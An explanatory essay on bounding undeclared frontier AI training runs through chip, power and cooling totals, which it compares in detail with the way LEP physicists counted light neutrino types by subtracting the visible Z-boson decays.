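# Bounding hidden AI training runs from chips, power and cooling: how far LEP's neutrino count carries over

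## What a hidden training run is, and how large one is in chips and megawatts

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It starts with a large set of meaningless numbers, the model's parameters, and repeatedly adjusts them using a body of data until the model works. For the most capable models, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together for months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders mostly learn about such runs when the companies responsible choose to disclose them. An outsider might be able to rule out a large undisclosed run from physical totals alone, by adding up the chips that factories have made, or the electricity and cooling that data centres use, subtracting everything with a known purpose, and checking whether the remainder is enough for a run. Physicists at CERN's LEP collider used a similar subtraction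 in 1989 to determine the number of types of light neutrino without detecting the neutrinos themselves.

Regulators want an answer because the laws on large models rely on developers to declare them. Intelligence services want to know what rival states are building. The parties to an agreement to limit training probably need an answer most, because a government or company that limits its own training on condition that others do the same is worse off if one of them cheats.

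Such agreements are now under discussion. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to ask the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At the end of November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart their systems may get, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

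All the more detailed proposals are vulnerable to undeclared computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly what they use their chips for, and outside auditors to check the reports. He points out that a company could get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would add a cap on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up of AI research by AI itself, by a year. But enforcing the cap depends on knowing a company's total computing power. A company that declares only four fifths of its chips can meet the cap on those and run what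 it likes on the rest.

Banning all training doesn't remove the problem of undeclared computation. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, would begin by checking that monitored chips do only inference (running finished models), and would verify training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against relying entirely on that order and notes that inference checks would also need measures to account for undeclared computation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says parties need high confidence that the other side has no large unreported data centres. It wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track fissile material, using methods that include satellite and infrared images and an accounting of the chip supply chain.

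### Terms

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP here always means a total, and chip speed is given in operations per second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest set of definitions, because it drafts an entire treaty. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This includes pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, and post-training, the later stages that refine an existing model. An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for such work, like Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips,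 so they base their rules on the combined computing capacity of a group of chips. A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and their power supply and cooling.

Chips differ a lot in speed, so a count of chips alone would mislead. The usual remedy is to convert the count into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, gives this example and compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and take about twice as long to process. The choice seldom matters when comparing chips, since most speed up by a similar factor when the numbers get shorter, but it does matter when working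 out how many chips a run needs. Epoch AI warns that all these figures are paper specifications and that performance in real use can be quite different.

### Four things "hidden" can mean

People who worry about hidden training runs can have rather different situations in mind:

- An unknown site. The developer trains the model in a data centre that outsiders don't know exists. The building still draws power and gives off heat.
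- Unrecorded chips. Chips leave the factory and then drop out of the records, for instance through smuggling. They may end up at a secret site, or in one hall of a famous one.
- A known site with an unknown use. Anyone can see the data centre, and its chip count may even be public, but outsiders can't tell whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model.
- A known run that nobody reported. Employees, a cloud provider or a foreign government knows about the run, but the developer never made the declaration that a law or agreement requires.

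Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem similarly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In their scheme, ruling out large-scale undeclared computing requires a verifier to account for the use of known AI data centres and, separately, to establish that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Physical totals help most with unknown sites and unrecorded chips, because these are missing from a count. For a known site whose use is unknown, they give little more than an upper limit. If a site has 50,000 H100e, that limits how much training it could have done, but you can't tell from the total whether it did any. When people already know about an unreported run, the failure is in the reporting, and a whistleblower or a subpoena will help more than a power meter.

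Whether a run is hidden also depends on who the outsider is, since a government may know what its own companies are training while a rival government does not.

### Where the thresholds lie

Lawmakers have set thresholds for AI training in FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Both laws rely initially on developers to count the FLOP they use.

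The treaty draft is far stricter. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard superintelligence built with present methods as an extinction risk. They call these thresholds best guesses. By their estimates, several released models already exceed the 10²⁴ limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

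The largest runs are much bigger than that, though developers rarely publish the figures. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run with a public estimate at the time. Larger ones have very likely followed. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP lasting 100 days is therefore a reasonable example of a frontier-scale project, and the calculations below use it as the reference run.

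### From operations to chips and megawatts

To turn a total of operations into a number of chips, divide it by what one chip can do in the time available:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 can do 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) operations a second at 16-bit precision. No training run achieves that rate, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and sometimes one breaks and holds up the rest. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that goes into useful arithmetic. Forty per cent is a fair working value for a large run; Scher and colleagues assume 50% in their cost estimates. At 40%, one H100 contributes 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). The reference run therefore takes about 290,000 H100e.

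The chip count gives a very rough estimate of power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. A reference run on actual H100s would therefore need about 400 MW. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so one kilowatt per H100e, or about 300 MW for the run, is close enough for a first estimate.

| Threshold | FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days | Power, very roughly |
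|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft: monitoring begins | 10²² | 3 | 3 kW |
| Treaty draft: post-training ban | 10²³ | 29 | 30 kW |
| Treaty draft: training ban | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 30 MW |
| Reference run | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 300 MW |

Three chips, or even 290, are too few to find by looking for a gap in world totals. The 290 would fit into 37 standard eight-chip servers. The EU's threshold corresponds to roughly the smallest operation that Baker and colleagues call large-scale, by which they mean thousands of chips running for several months. The hardware becomes conspicuous only towards the bottom of the table, and even the reference run uses a small share of a world stock of many millions of H100e.

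Scher and colleagues take a different approach to the small end. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, because they reason that illegal training on so few chips would be infeasibly slow. That is right for the main ban, since 16 H100e at 40% utilisation need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they need only about six months to reach the post-training limit of 10²³, which a patient violator could accept. To carry out the reference run in 100 days with no cluster above 16 H100e, a violator would have to coordinate more than 18,000 separate clusters. The draft's definition tries to rule that out too, by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are.

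### How the answer moves

The figure of 290,000 depends on choices that belong to whoever is doing the training. Here is the number of H100e for 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision under other assumptions:

| Duration | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,300,000 | 980,000 | 780,000 |
| 100 days | 390,000 | 290,000 | 230,000 |
| 180 days | 220,000 | 160,000 | 130,000 |
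| 365 days | 110,000 | 80,000 | 64,000 |

Duration matters more than utilisation, because engineers can raise a chip's utilisation only so far, while a secret project may be able to run for longer. A year-long run at 40% utilisation needs 80,000 H100e and about 80 MW. Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation roughly halves the number of chips needed, because each chip does twice as many operations a second and Scher and colleagues count those operations at full value. A developer who takes a year, works in 8-bit and reaches 50% utilisation gets to 10²⁷ FLOP with about 32,000 H100e. A hurried, inefficient developer needs forty times as many. So a finding that "no more than 100,000 H100e are missing" excludes the reference run as defined, but not a slower run of the same size.

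A slow run is exposed to discovery for longer, and its model may be out of date when it is finished. Waiting to start reduces the number of chips needed, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the operations needed to reach a fixed capability fall about threefold each year. If that continues, a year from now a model as capable as today's reference run could produce would take about 98,000 H100e running for 100 days, and the year after it would take about 33,000.

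## How LEP counted neutrinos it could not see

The subtraction that physicists made in 1989 concerns the Z boson, an electrically neutral particle about 97 times as heavy as a proton and one of the carriers of the weak nuclear force. To make Z bosons in large numbers, CERN built the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where electrons collided head-on with their antiparticles, positrons. A Z boson lasts about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds and then decays into a lighter particle and the matching antiparticle. The four detectors around the ring recorded only these products.

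When a Z boson decayed into neutrinos, the detectors recorded nothing, because neutrinos have no electric charge and nearly all of them pass straight through a detector. In 1989 physicists knew of three types of neutrino, each paired with a charged lepton (the electron, the muon or the tau). Each pair, along with two quarks, makes up a "family" of matter particles. Theory gave no reason why there should be exactly three families. The charged members of a fourth family might be too heavy for any accelerator to produce, but the known neutrinos were all very light, so a fourth would probably be light too, and some Z bosons would then decay into it.

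Before LEP, the evidence still allowed for more than three types of neutrino. Blondel (2018) recalls in *The third family of neutrinos* that when theorists first raised the question, the upper bound was about 6,000 types, enough to wash out the signal LEP was to look for. By 1989, several lines of evidence had lowered the bound to a handful. These included the supernova of 1987 and the amount of helium in the universe, which depends on how many types of neutrino existed just after the Big Bang. A review that year gave a best estimate of 2.1 types, with an error of about 0.5, and found that "four families still provide a reasonable fit".

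### Why another neutrino widens the Z and lowers its peak

If you raise the collision energy step by step and count the Z bosons produced at each step, the count rises to a peak at about 91.2 GeV and then falls. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass; a proton's mass is 0.94 GeV.) The peak is spread over a range of energies because a particle as short-lived as the Z boson has no exact mass, and the shorter a particle's life, the wider its peak. Physicists call the width of the Z peak its total width, Γ_Z, which is about 2.5 GeV.

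Every way in which the Z can decay is a channel, and each channel has a partial width, which is larger the more often the Z decays that way. The partial widths add up to the total:

Γ_Z = Γ_had + Γ_ee + Γ_μμ + Γ_ττ + Γ_inv

Here Γ_had covers decays into quarks, which immediately turn into sprays of composite particles called hadrons. The next three terms cover decays into charged leptons. The last term, the invisible width, is what remains after subtracting the detected channels.

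A water tank with several holes behaves in much the same way. Another hole makes the tank empty faster, even if you can't see where the new stream goes, and a smaller share of the water leaves through each old hole. Another type of neutrino would make the Z decay faster, which would broaden its peak, and a smaller share of Z bosons would decay visibly.

The final figures are in *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance* (2005), a joint paper by the LEP experiments and their counterpart at Stanford. An MeV is a thousandth of a GeV.

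| Channel | Partial width (MeV) | Share of decays |
|---|---|---|
| Hadrons | 1,744.4 | 69.9% |
| Charged leptons, all three | 251.8 | 10.1% |
| Invisible | 499.0 | 20.0% |
| Total | 2,495.2 | 100% |

Theory predicts that each type of neutrino adds about 167 MeV to the Z's width, so an invisible width of 499 MeV corresponds to three types. A fourth would increase the total width by about 6.7%.

The height of the peak is even more sensitive. Physicists express how often a given outcome happens as a cross-section, the effective target area that the colliding particles present for it, in units called nanobarns (nb). At the top of the peak the cross-section for producing hadrons is

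σ_had = (12π / m_Z²) × (Γ_ee / Γ_Z) × (Γ_had / Γ_Z)

where m_Z is the mass of the Z. The first factor comes to 1,765 nb. The second is the share of Z decays that produce an electron and a positron, which matters because making a Z from such a pair is the same process run backwards. The third is the share of decays that produce hadrons. Multiplying 1,765 by 0.0337 and 0.699 gives 41.5 nb.

The total width appears twice in this expression, so an extra neutrino type lowers the peak in two ways. The collisions make fewer Z bosons at that energy, and a smaller share of them decay into hadrons. With four types, the peak would fall by about 12%, to 36.4 nb. Physicists could therefore look for a fourth type by counting hadrons, which are easy to detect.

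### The formula, worked through

To turn the height of the peak into a number of neutrinos, it helps to measure everything in units of one charged-lepton width, Γ_ℓℓ. The three charged leptons have practically equal widths; the LEP experiments checked this to about 0.3%. Let R_ℓ be the hadronic width in these units, Γ_had / Γ_ℓℓ. Experimenters get it by comparing the number of hadronic decays with the number of leptonic ones. Putting R_ℓ into the expression for the peak and solving for the total width gives

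Γ_Z / Γ_ℓℓ = (12π R_ℓ / (m_Z² σ_had))^½

Subtracting the visible channels then leaves the neutrinos:

N_ν (Γ_νν / Γ_ℓℓ)_SM = (12π R_ℓ / (m_Z² σ_had))^½ − R_ℓ − 3 − δ_τ

N_ν is the number of light neutrino types. The bracket with the subscript SM is the width of one neutrino channel divided by the width of one charged-lepton channel. Physicists calculate this ratio as 1.991 from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. The 3 is the number of charged leptons. The last term, δ_τ = −0.002, corrects for the tau's mass, which slightly reduces the width of the tau channel.

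The LEP values are m_Z = 91.19 GeV, R_ℓ = 20.767 and σ_had = 41.54 nb. In the units the formula needs, 41.54 nb is 1.067 × 10⁻⁴ GeV⁻², and m_Z² is 8,315 GeV², so their product is 0.887. Then:

- 12π × 20.767 ÷ 0.887 is about 882.6, and its square root is 29.708. The Z is as wide as 29.708 charged-lepton channels.
- Taking away 20.767 for the hadrons leaves 8.941.
- Taking away 3 for the charged leptons, and adding back the 0.002 for the tau, leaves 5.943.
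- Dividing by 1.991 gives 2.98 neutrinos.

Theory has to supply the size of one neutrino channel, because subtraction gives only the total size of the remainder, not the number of channels in it. The calculation uses a ratio of widths because uncertainties that affect both widths, such as those from the top quark's mass, largely cancel.

The remainder is a fifth of the total, so an error in the large terms is proportionally larger in the remainder. If the detectors had missed 1% of the hadronic decays without anyone noticing, the missed decays would have added 0.1 to the neutrino count. A 1% error in the luminosity, the measure of how many collisions the machine delivered, shifts the count by 0.075.

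Luminosity deserves the most attention because no one can count the invisible decays. Physicists infer their share from how far the visible decays fall short of the total the machine should have produced, and they need the luminosity to calculate that total. They don't need it to compare two visible channels, because the number of collisions cancels out.

At LEP the scale came from Bhabha scattering, in which an electron and a positron bounce off each other at a small angle. This happens almost entirely through the electromagnetic force, so theorists can calculate its cross-section very precisely. Each experiment counted these events with detectors close to the beam line. Dividing the count by the cross-section gave the luminosity.

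### The first results, in October 1989

The Stanford Linear Collider produced Z bosons before LEP did. Its Mark II detector recorded one in April 1989 and had collected 106 by 24 July, which gave an estimate of 3.8 ± 1.4 neutrino types, too imprecise to settle the number. LEP produced its first collisions in August. A run from 20 September to 9 October gave each of its four experiments around 3,000 Z decays, and they presented their results together at CERN on 13 October. According to Blondel, the combined number of neutrino types was 3.12 ± 0.19.

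ALEPH, one of the four experiments, took measurements at seven energies on and around the peak (Decamp, Deschizeaux and colleagues, 1989, *Determination of the number of light neutrino species*). At 91.27 GeV, where it took the most data, it recorded 1,156 hadronic decays and 1,295 Bhabha events. Theory and a simulation of the detector put the Bhabha cross-section at about 31 nb. Multiplying that by 1,156/1,295 and making a small correction for missed decays gives a hadronic cross-section of roughly 28 nb.

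This is well below 41.5 nb because an electron or positron often radiates away some energy just before colliding, which takes the collision off the peak. The size of that loss is well known, and correcting for it raises the peak by more than a third. ALEPH's corrected peak was 39.1 ± 1.6 nb.

With so little data, the width of the peak was almost no use for counting neutrinos. ALEPH measured it as 2.68 ± 0.15 GeV, an error nearly as large as the width that one type of neutrino adds. Alone, that measurement would have given slightly more than four types, give or take one. The height had an error of 4%, and a fourth neutrino would have lowered it by 12%, so the result of 3.27 ± 0.30 types came mostly from the height. Decamp and colleagues excluded a fourth light type at 98% confidence.

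The team also checked its hadronic count by selecting the events twice, once from the tracks of charged particles and once from the energy deposited in the detector. The two samples overlapped by 95%, and it could explain the differences. The luminosity had an uncertainty of 2%, which was small enough in 1989 but would have been far too large for the later measurements.

### A deficit that lasted nearly twenty years

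The four experiments recorded about 17 million Z decays by 1995. As the statistical errors shrank, the experimenters had to look for disturbances nobody had worried about before. The gravity of the moon and sun stretched the ring slightly, which changed the beam energy. Heavy rain and the water level of Lake Geneva had the same effect, and stray current from passing electric trains disturbed the magnets. Each experiment also replaced its luminosity detector, which cut the experimental error from around 1% to less than 0.1%.

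The measured number of neutrinos settled a little below three. *Theory of Z boson decays*, by Novikov, Okun and colleagues, gives a preliminary combination from the late 1990s of 2.994 ± 0.011, within one standard deviation of three. The final combination was 2.9840 ± 0.0082, which is two standard deviations below three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The four experiments individually measured 2.983, 2.984, 2.978 and 2.984, all below three.

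A gap of this size did not threaten the count of three families. For four neutrinos to look like three, the luminosity would have to be wrong by about 12%, a hundred times more than anyone thought possible. But the deficit could have been a sign that the ordinary neutrinos were mixed with heavier ones that don't interact through the weak force. The Z would then decay into neutrinos slightly less often than the Standard Model predicts, and the count would come out just under three. Jadach (2003), in *Theoretical error of luminosity cross section at LEP*, mentioned models of this kind in a footnote.

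Jadach's main subject was the luminosity. The number of neutrinos was the one major LEP result that depended critically on it, and by then the largest part of the luminosity error came from the calculated rate of Bhabha scattering. That theoretical error had been about 2% in the years before LEP and 0.5% when LEP started, and a series of improved calculations had since reduced it to between 0.05% and 0.06%. Jadach went through its components one by one and judged the estimate "rather solid". He thought a better calculation was feasible, but left open whether it would make the deficit disappear or grow.

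The explanation came in two parts in 2019. Voutsinas, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP*, found the larger part in the beams, not in the theory of Bhabha scattering.

LEP's particles travelled in bunches of more than a hundred billion. After an electron bounced off a positron at a small angle, it still had to fly past or through the rest of the oncoming positron bunch, whose opposite charge pulled it back towards the beam line. The electron bunch did the same to the positron on the other side. The deflection was only about 13 millionths of a radian for particles that left the beam at an angle of about 31 thousandths. But the second angle was the inner edge of one experiment's luminosity detector, so some particles that should have just hit the edge missed it. The same pull brought a few extra particles in at the outer edge, too few to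 make up for the loss because Bhabha scattering gets much rarer as the angle increases.

So the experiments had counted too few Bhabha events and underestimated the luminosity by about 0.1%. This made the hadronic peak look too high, and a higher peak implies fewer types of neutrino. Correcting the bias added 0.007 to the count. That correction and a small update to the theoretical ratio of widths raised the count to 2.9918 ± 0.0081, which halved the deficit.

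Accelerator physicists had long known that colliding bunches deflect each other, but designers of a planned linear collider were the first to realise that this would affect a luminosity measurement. While studying the Future Circular Collider, Voutsinas and colleagues noticed that the deflection had already biased the measurements at LEP. As far as they know, none of the LEP experiments had allowed for this bias, which was larger than the entire luminosity error they had reported. Agreement between the four experiments had not revealed it, because all four sat on the same ring and used the same kind of measurement. DELPHI's bias was only about half as large as the others', because its luminosity detector covered wider angles, but the difference was too small to detect given the error of a single experiment.

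*Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP and the number of light neutrino species* (Janot and Jadach, 2019) supplied the second part. It recalculated the rate of Bhabha events per unit of luminosity, using the newer theory and data that Jadach had hoped for in 2003, and found the rate 0.048% lower than the experiments had assumed. At a lower rate, the events that the detectors counted represent more luminosity, so this correction went in the same direction as the first. Unlike the beam-beam effect, it was within the 0.061% error that theorists had quoted. The recalculation also reduced that error to 0.037%.

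They then refitted the data of all four experiments, adding one correction at a time:

| Correction added | Hadronic peak (nb) | Neutrino types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.540 | 2.9846 ± 0.0082 |
| Newer theoretical ratio of widths | 41.540 | 2.9856 ± 0.0081 |
| Bhabha scattering through a Z boson | 41.539 | 2.9857 ± 0.0080 |
| Extra pairs of light particles | 41.529 | 2.9875 ± 0.0078 |
| Vacuum polarisation | 41.520 | 2.9893 ± 0.0074 |
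| Beam-beam effect | 41.480 | 2.9963 ± 0.0074 |

The starting value differs from the published 2.9840 only because of rounding. Vacuum polarisation is the effect of short-lived particle pairs on the photon that an electron and a positron exchange when they scatter. The extra pairs are real or short-lived particles that accompany some Bhabha events. Only OPAL, another of the four experiments, had already corrected for them.

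The final number, 2.9963 ± 0.0074, is half a standard deviation below three. More than half of the change came from the beam-beam effect.

Every correction moved the count toward three, the answer everybody expected, so physicists might have stopped looking for corrections once they reached it. The largest correction is evidence against this, because it came out of design work for another collider. Its size rests on calculation, though. Voutsinas and colleagues worked out how the effect might be seen in the old LEP data, and found that even with all four experiments combined, the best test would reach only 1.4 standard deviations. Their simulation did agree with a separate numerical calculation of the average deflection to within 0.4%. They put the overall uncertainty of the correction at about 6% of its size, far too little to bring the deficit back.

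### Checks that don't use the subtraction

Physicists can also count decays into neutrinos more directly. Sometimes the electron or positron emits a photon just before the collision. If the resulting Z decays into neutrinos, the detector records only that photon. Counting these events gives the rate of invisible decays without adding up the visible ones.

*Number of Light Neutrino Types from Collider Experiments* (Karlen, 2020) reviews the results. Before LEP, five experiments at lower energies had found 3.9 such events in total above the expected background, which limited the number of neutrino types to fewer than 4.8 at 95% confidence. The process is far more common near the Z peak, where the LEP experiments observed several thousand events and measured 3.00 ± 0.08 types. Adding data from LEP's later running at higher energies changes this to 2.92 ± 0.05.

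That is about seven times less precise than the width method, and also slightly low. It couldn't have exposed a luminosity bias of 0.1%, but it does confirm that the missing decays happen at about the rate the subtraction implies. If a mistake in the visible channels had produced the missing part of the width, the lone photons would not be expected to match it.

Two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have also measured the invisible width, using proton collisions. They count events in which a spray of hadrons recoils against nothing visible, then divide by the number of similar events in which the Z decays into charged leptons, so the luminosity cancels. CMS published 523 ± 16 MeV in 2022, and ATLAS published 506 ± 12 MeV in 2023. At 167 MeV per neutrino, these correspond to about 3.1 and 3.0 types. Both results agree with LEP's 499.0 ± 1.5 MeV but are roughly a tenth as precise. They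 provide a check that doesn't depend on LEP's beams or Bhabha detectors.

Blondel objects to the labels "direct" for the photon method and "indirect" for the width method, which people often use as if they made the width method weaker. He thinks physicists should ask how large a result's statistical and systematic errors are, and how much it depends on a model. The width method does well by these standards. The tau neutrino is a good example of why the labels mislead. Its existence had been well established since 1986 from the way the tau decays, and the LEP experiments included it in their count in 1989, but nobody observed one interacting with matter until 2000.

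### Neutrinos the count could not rule out

In this result, "light" means lighter than half the Z mass, or about 45.6 GeV. A Z boson at rest can't decay into two particles that together weigh more than it does, so a neutrino above that limit adds nothing to the width. Slightly below the limit, the decay is possible but rare. With its small sample in 1989, ALEPH could exclude a fourth neutrino only up to about 30 GeV.

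A neutrino with a mass of 45 GeV would be unusual, since the three known neutrinos have almost no mass, but that doesn't rule it out. A fourth family with a heavy neutrino remained a possibility for more than twenty years after the LEP result.

The discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012 closed most of this gap. The collider's proton collisions produce the Higgs mainly when two gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, fuse through a loop of heavy quarks. In the Standard Model, almost all of the contribution comes from the top quark. A fourth family would add two more heavy quarks to the loop, each contributing about as much as the top. The Higgs couples to particles in proportion to their mass, and this stronger coupling makes up for the reduction that a large mass would otherwise cause. The process would be three times as strong, and because its rate goes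 as the square of its strength, the collider would produce about nine times as many Higgs bosons.

The experiments found roughly the number of Higgs bosons expected for three families. A fourth family's particles would also have suppressed the decay of the Higgs into two photons, one of the clearest signals in its discovery. In 2012, Otto Eberhardt and colleagues combined the Higgs results with other precision data and excluded a simple fourth family at 5.3 standard deviations.

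"Simple" here means a heavier copy of the known three that gets its mass from the same Higgs boson. The argument depends on the link between mass and coupling, so heavy quarks and leptons that get their mass another way don't have to raise the Higgs rate. Theories with more than one kind of Higgs boson can also loosen the constraint. Experimenters have to search for such particles separately.

The Higgs data help little with the other exception, sterile neutrinos, which don't couple to the Z at all. A sterile neutrino could be lighter than an electron and still contribute nothing to the width, because the Z would never decay into it. LEP therefore counted only light neutrinos that interact through the weak force with normal strength. Novikov and colleagues point out that a further family could also escape the count if it had no neutrino.

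A new particle that couples to the Z more weakly than an ordinary neutrino does would add a fraction of a neutrino's contribution to the Z's invisible width. *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance* limits any such addition to less than 2.0 MeV at 95% confidence, about 1% of what one ordinary neutrino contributes. The calculation starts from a measured invisible width that was 2.7 MeV below the prediction. To keep that shortfall from making the limit too strict, it considers only values above the lowest Standard Model prediction. The luminosity corrections of 2019 raise the measured width by roughly 1.5 MeV, so the same calculation would give a somewhat weaker limit today.

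## Writing the same balance for computing power

On paper, the same subtraction works for AI chips. Every chip ever made is either out of action, doing something the verifier knows about, or doing something the verifier doesn't know about. So:

hidden compute = chips produced − chips retired or idle − accounted compute

All the terms are in H100e and refer to the same date. Accounted compute is computing power whose location, owner and use the verifier knows. If the other terms are right, the residual is the most that hidden runs could be using on that date.

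The comparison with LEP is an analogy, so the success of the neutrino count is not evidence that a chip count will succeed. But physicists know why their subtraction worked, and it's possible to check whether the same reasons apply to chips.

Nobody seems to have published the comparison with LEP, though several authors have published all or part of the subtraction. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) come closest, in *How to Catch a GPU*. They start with 20.2 million AI chips produced and subtract the 15.7 million that had been traced to an owner, which leaves 4.5 million. Both starting figures are Epoch AI's and are evidently in H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100e could carry out three reference runs at once. The step from 4.5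 million to one million is a judgement, and they give no error for it.

Others have applied the same balance on a smaller scale. Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for a check within one data centre, where the declared uses have to add up to the total inferred from power meters and other sensors. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the idea to electricity. The readings from meters along a power line have to add up to the reading at its head, apart from small losses, so an undeclared load creates a gap between the two.

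### The terms side by side

| LEP | Computing power | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Total width of the Z | Chips produced | The width shows in the shape of the peak; no single measurement gives the number of chips |
| Visible decays | Accounted compute | Decay products identify the decay; a chip looks the same whatever it is computing |
| Invisible width | Residual | Both contain harmless things as well as anything new |
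| The three known neutrinos | Legitimate owners nobody has listed | Theory predicts the size of the first but not of the second |
| Luminosity | Production records | Theorists can calculate the Bhabha rate; the records are estimates or declarations |
| Width per neutrino | Chips per run | Nature fixes the first; the developer chooses the second |

Retired and idle chips have no counterpart at LEP, since every Z boson decays.

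The row about known neutrinos matters because LEP's remainder wasn't zero. It was reassuring only because it matched the prediction for three neutrinos. The 4.5 million H100e left over in Koopmanschap and Barten's subtraction also have ordinary explanations. About 1.1 million belong to owners in China, and the rest to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. But no theory predicts how many chips small companies and universities should have, so the only way to shrink this part of the remainder is to identify the owners.

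Knowing who bought chips doesn't tell a verifier where they are. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project had located an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. A verifier who also required locations would therefore have had a residual of more than half the world total.

### Whether LEP's four conditions hold

The neutrino count depended on four conditions. The decay channels added up to a known total. Each extra type of neutrino would have added a fixed amount that theorists could calculate. Bhabha scattering gave an independent absolute scale. And any light neutrino with normal interactions had to widen the Z resonance.

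The chips in all locations must sum to the total, because each chip is a physical object that has to be somewhere. But the total is hard to know. Public estimates mostly count chips sold rather than chips made. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025. A count of sales would leave these out, although by the usual conversion they amount to about 700,000 H100e, enough for two reference runs.

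The term for retired and idle chips is also poorly known. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running. The difference, as large as 13 reference runs, comes from an assumption that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The sales total makes no explicit allowance for retirement, although Nvidia's chips probably last three to six years. An owner could also report chips as idle while training on them, so a cautious verifier would subtract only the chips that inspectors had seen destroyed or sealed.

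The condition that each hidden unit adds a fixed amount fails outright, because the number of H100e needed for 10²⁷ FLOP varies at least fortyfold with the developer's choices. Parshall gets the number down to about 20,000 by assuming a two-year run at 8-bit precision.

There is some limit to how slow a run can sensibly be, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Parshall uses a formula from earlier Epoch AI research for the longest run worth starting:

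T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth, on a logarithmic scale, of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If these three quantities grow 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, which Parshall gives as today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Completing 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would take at least 107,000 H100e at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Under a treaty that held yearly growth to 6%, 50% and 3%, T would be about two years, which gives the figure of 20,000 H100e. So an agreement that slows AI progress also makes slow secret runs more worthwhile, and reduces the number of chips they need by a factor of five.

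Neutrino types also come in whole numbers, so physicists could read the first LEP results, 3.12 ± 0.19, as three. But chips can go missing in any quantity, so a residual of 0.12 of a reference run might be a real cluster of 35,000 H100e. The chip balance can therefore give only an upper limit, like the LEP limit of 2.0 MeV on any extra invisible width. To set that limit, the verifier has to choose a size and a maximum duration for the run to be excluded.

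Outsiders depend largely on financial reports for the absolute scale. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by dividing its revenue by estimated prices, so prices set 1% too high make the total 1% too low. The nearest thing to Bhabha scattering would be a count of parts. Advanced AI chips need logic wafers, which hold the circuits, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing parts used with parts supplied as a cross-check on the sales figures. This check is only partly independent, because the estimate of parts used starts from the same figures.

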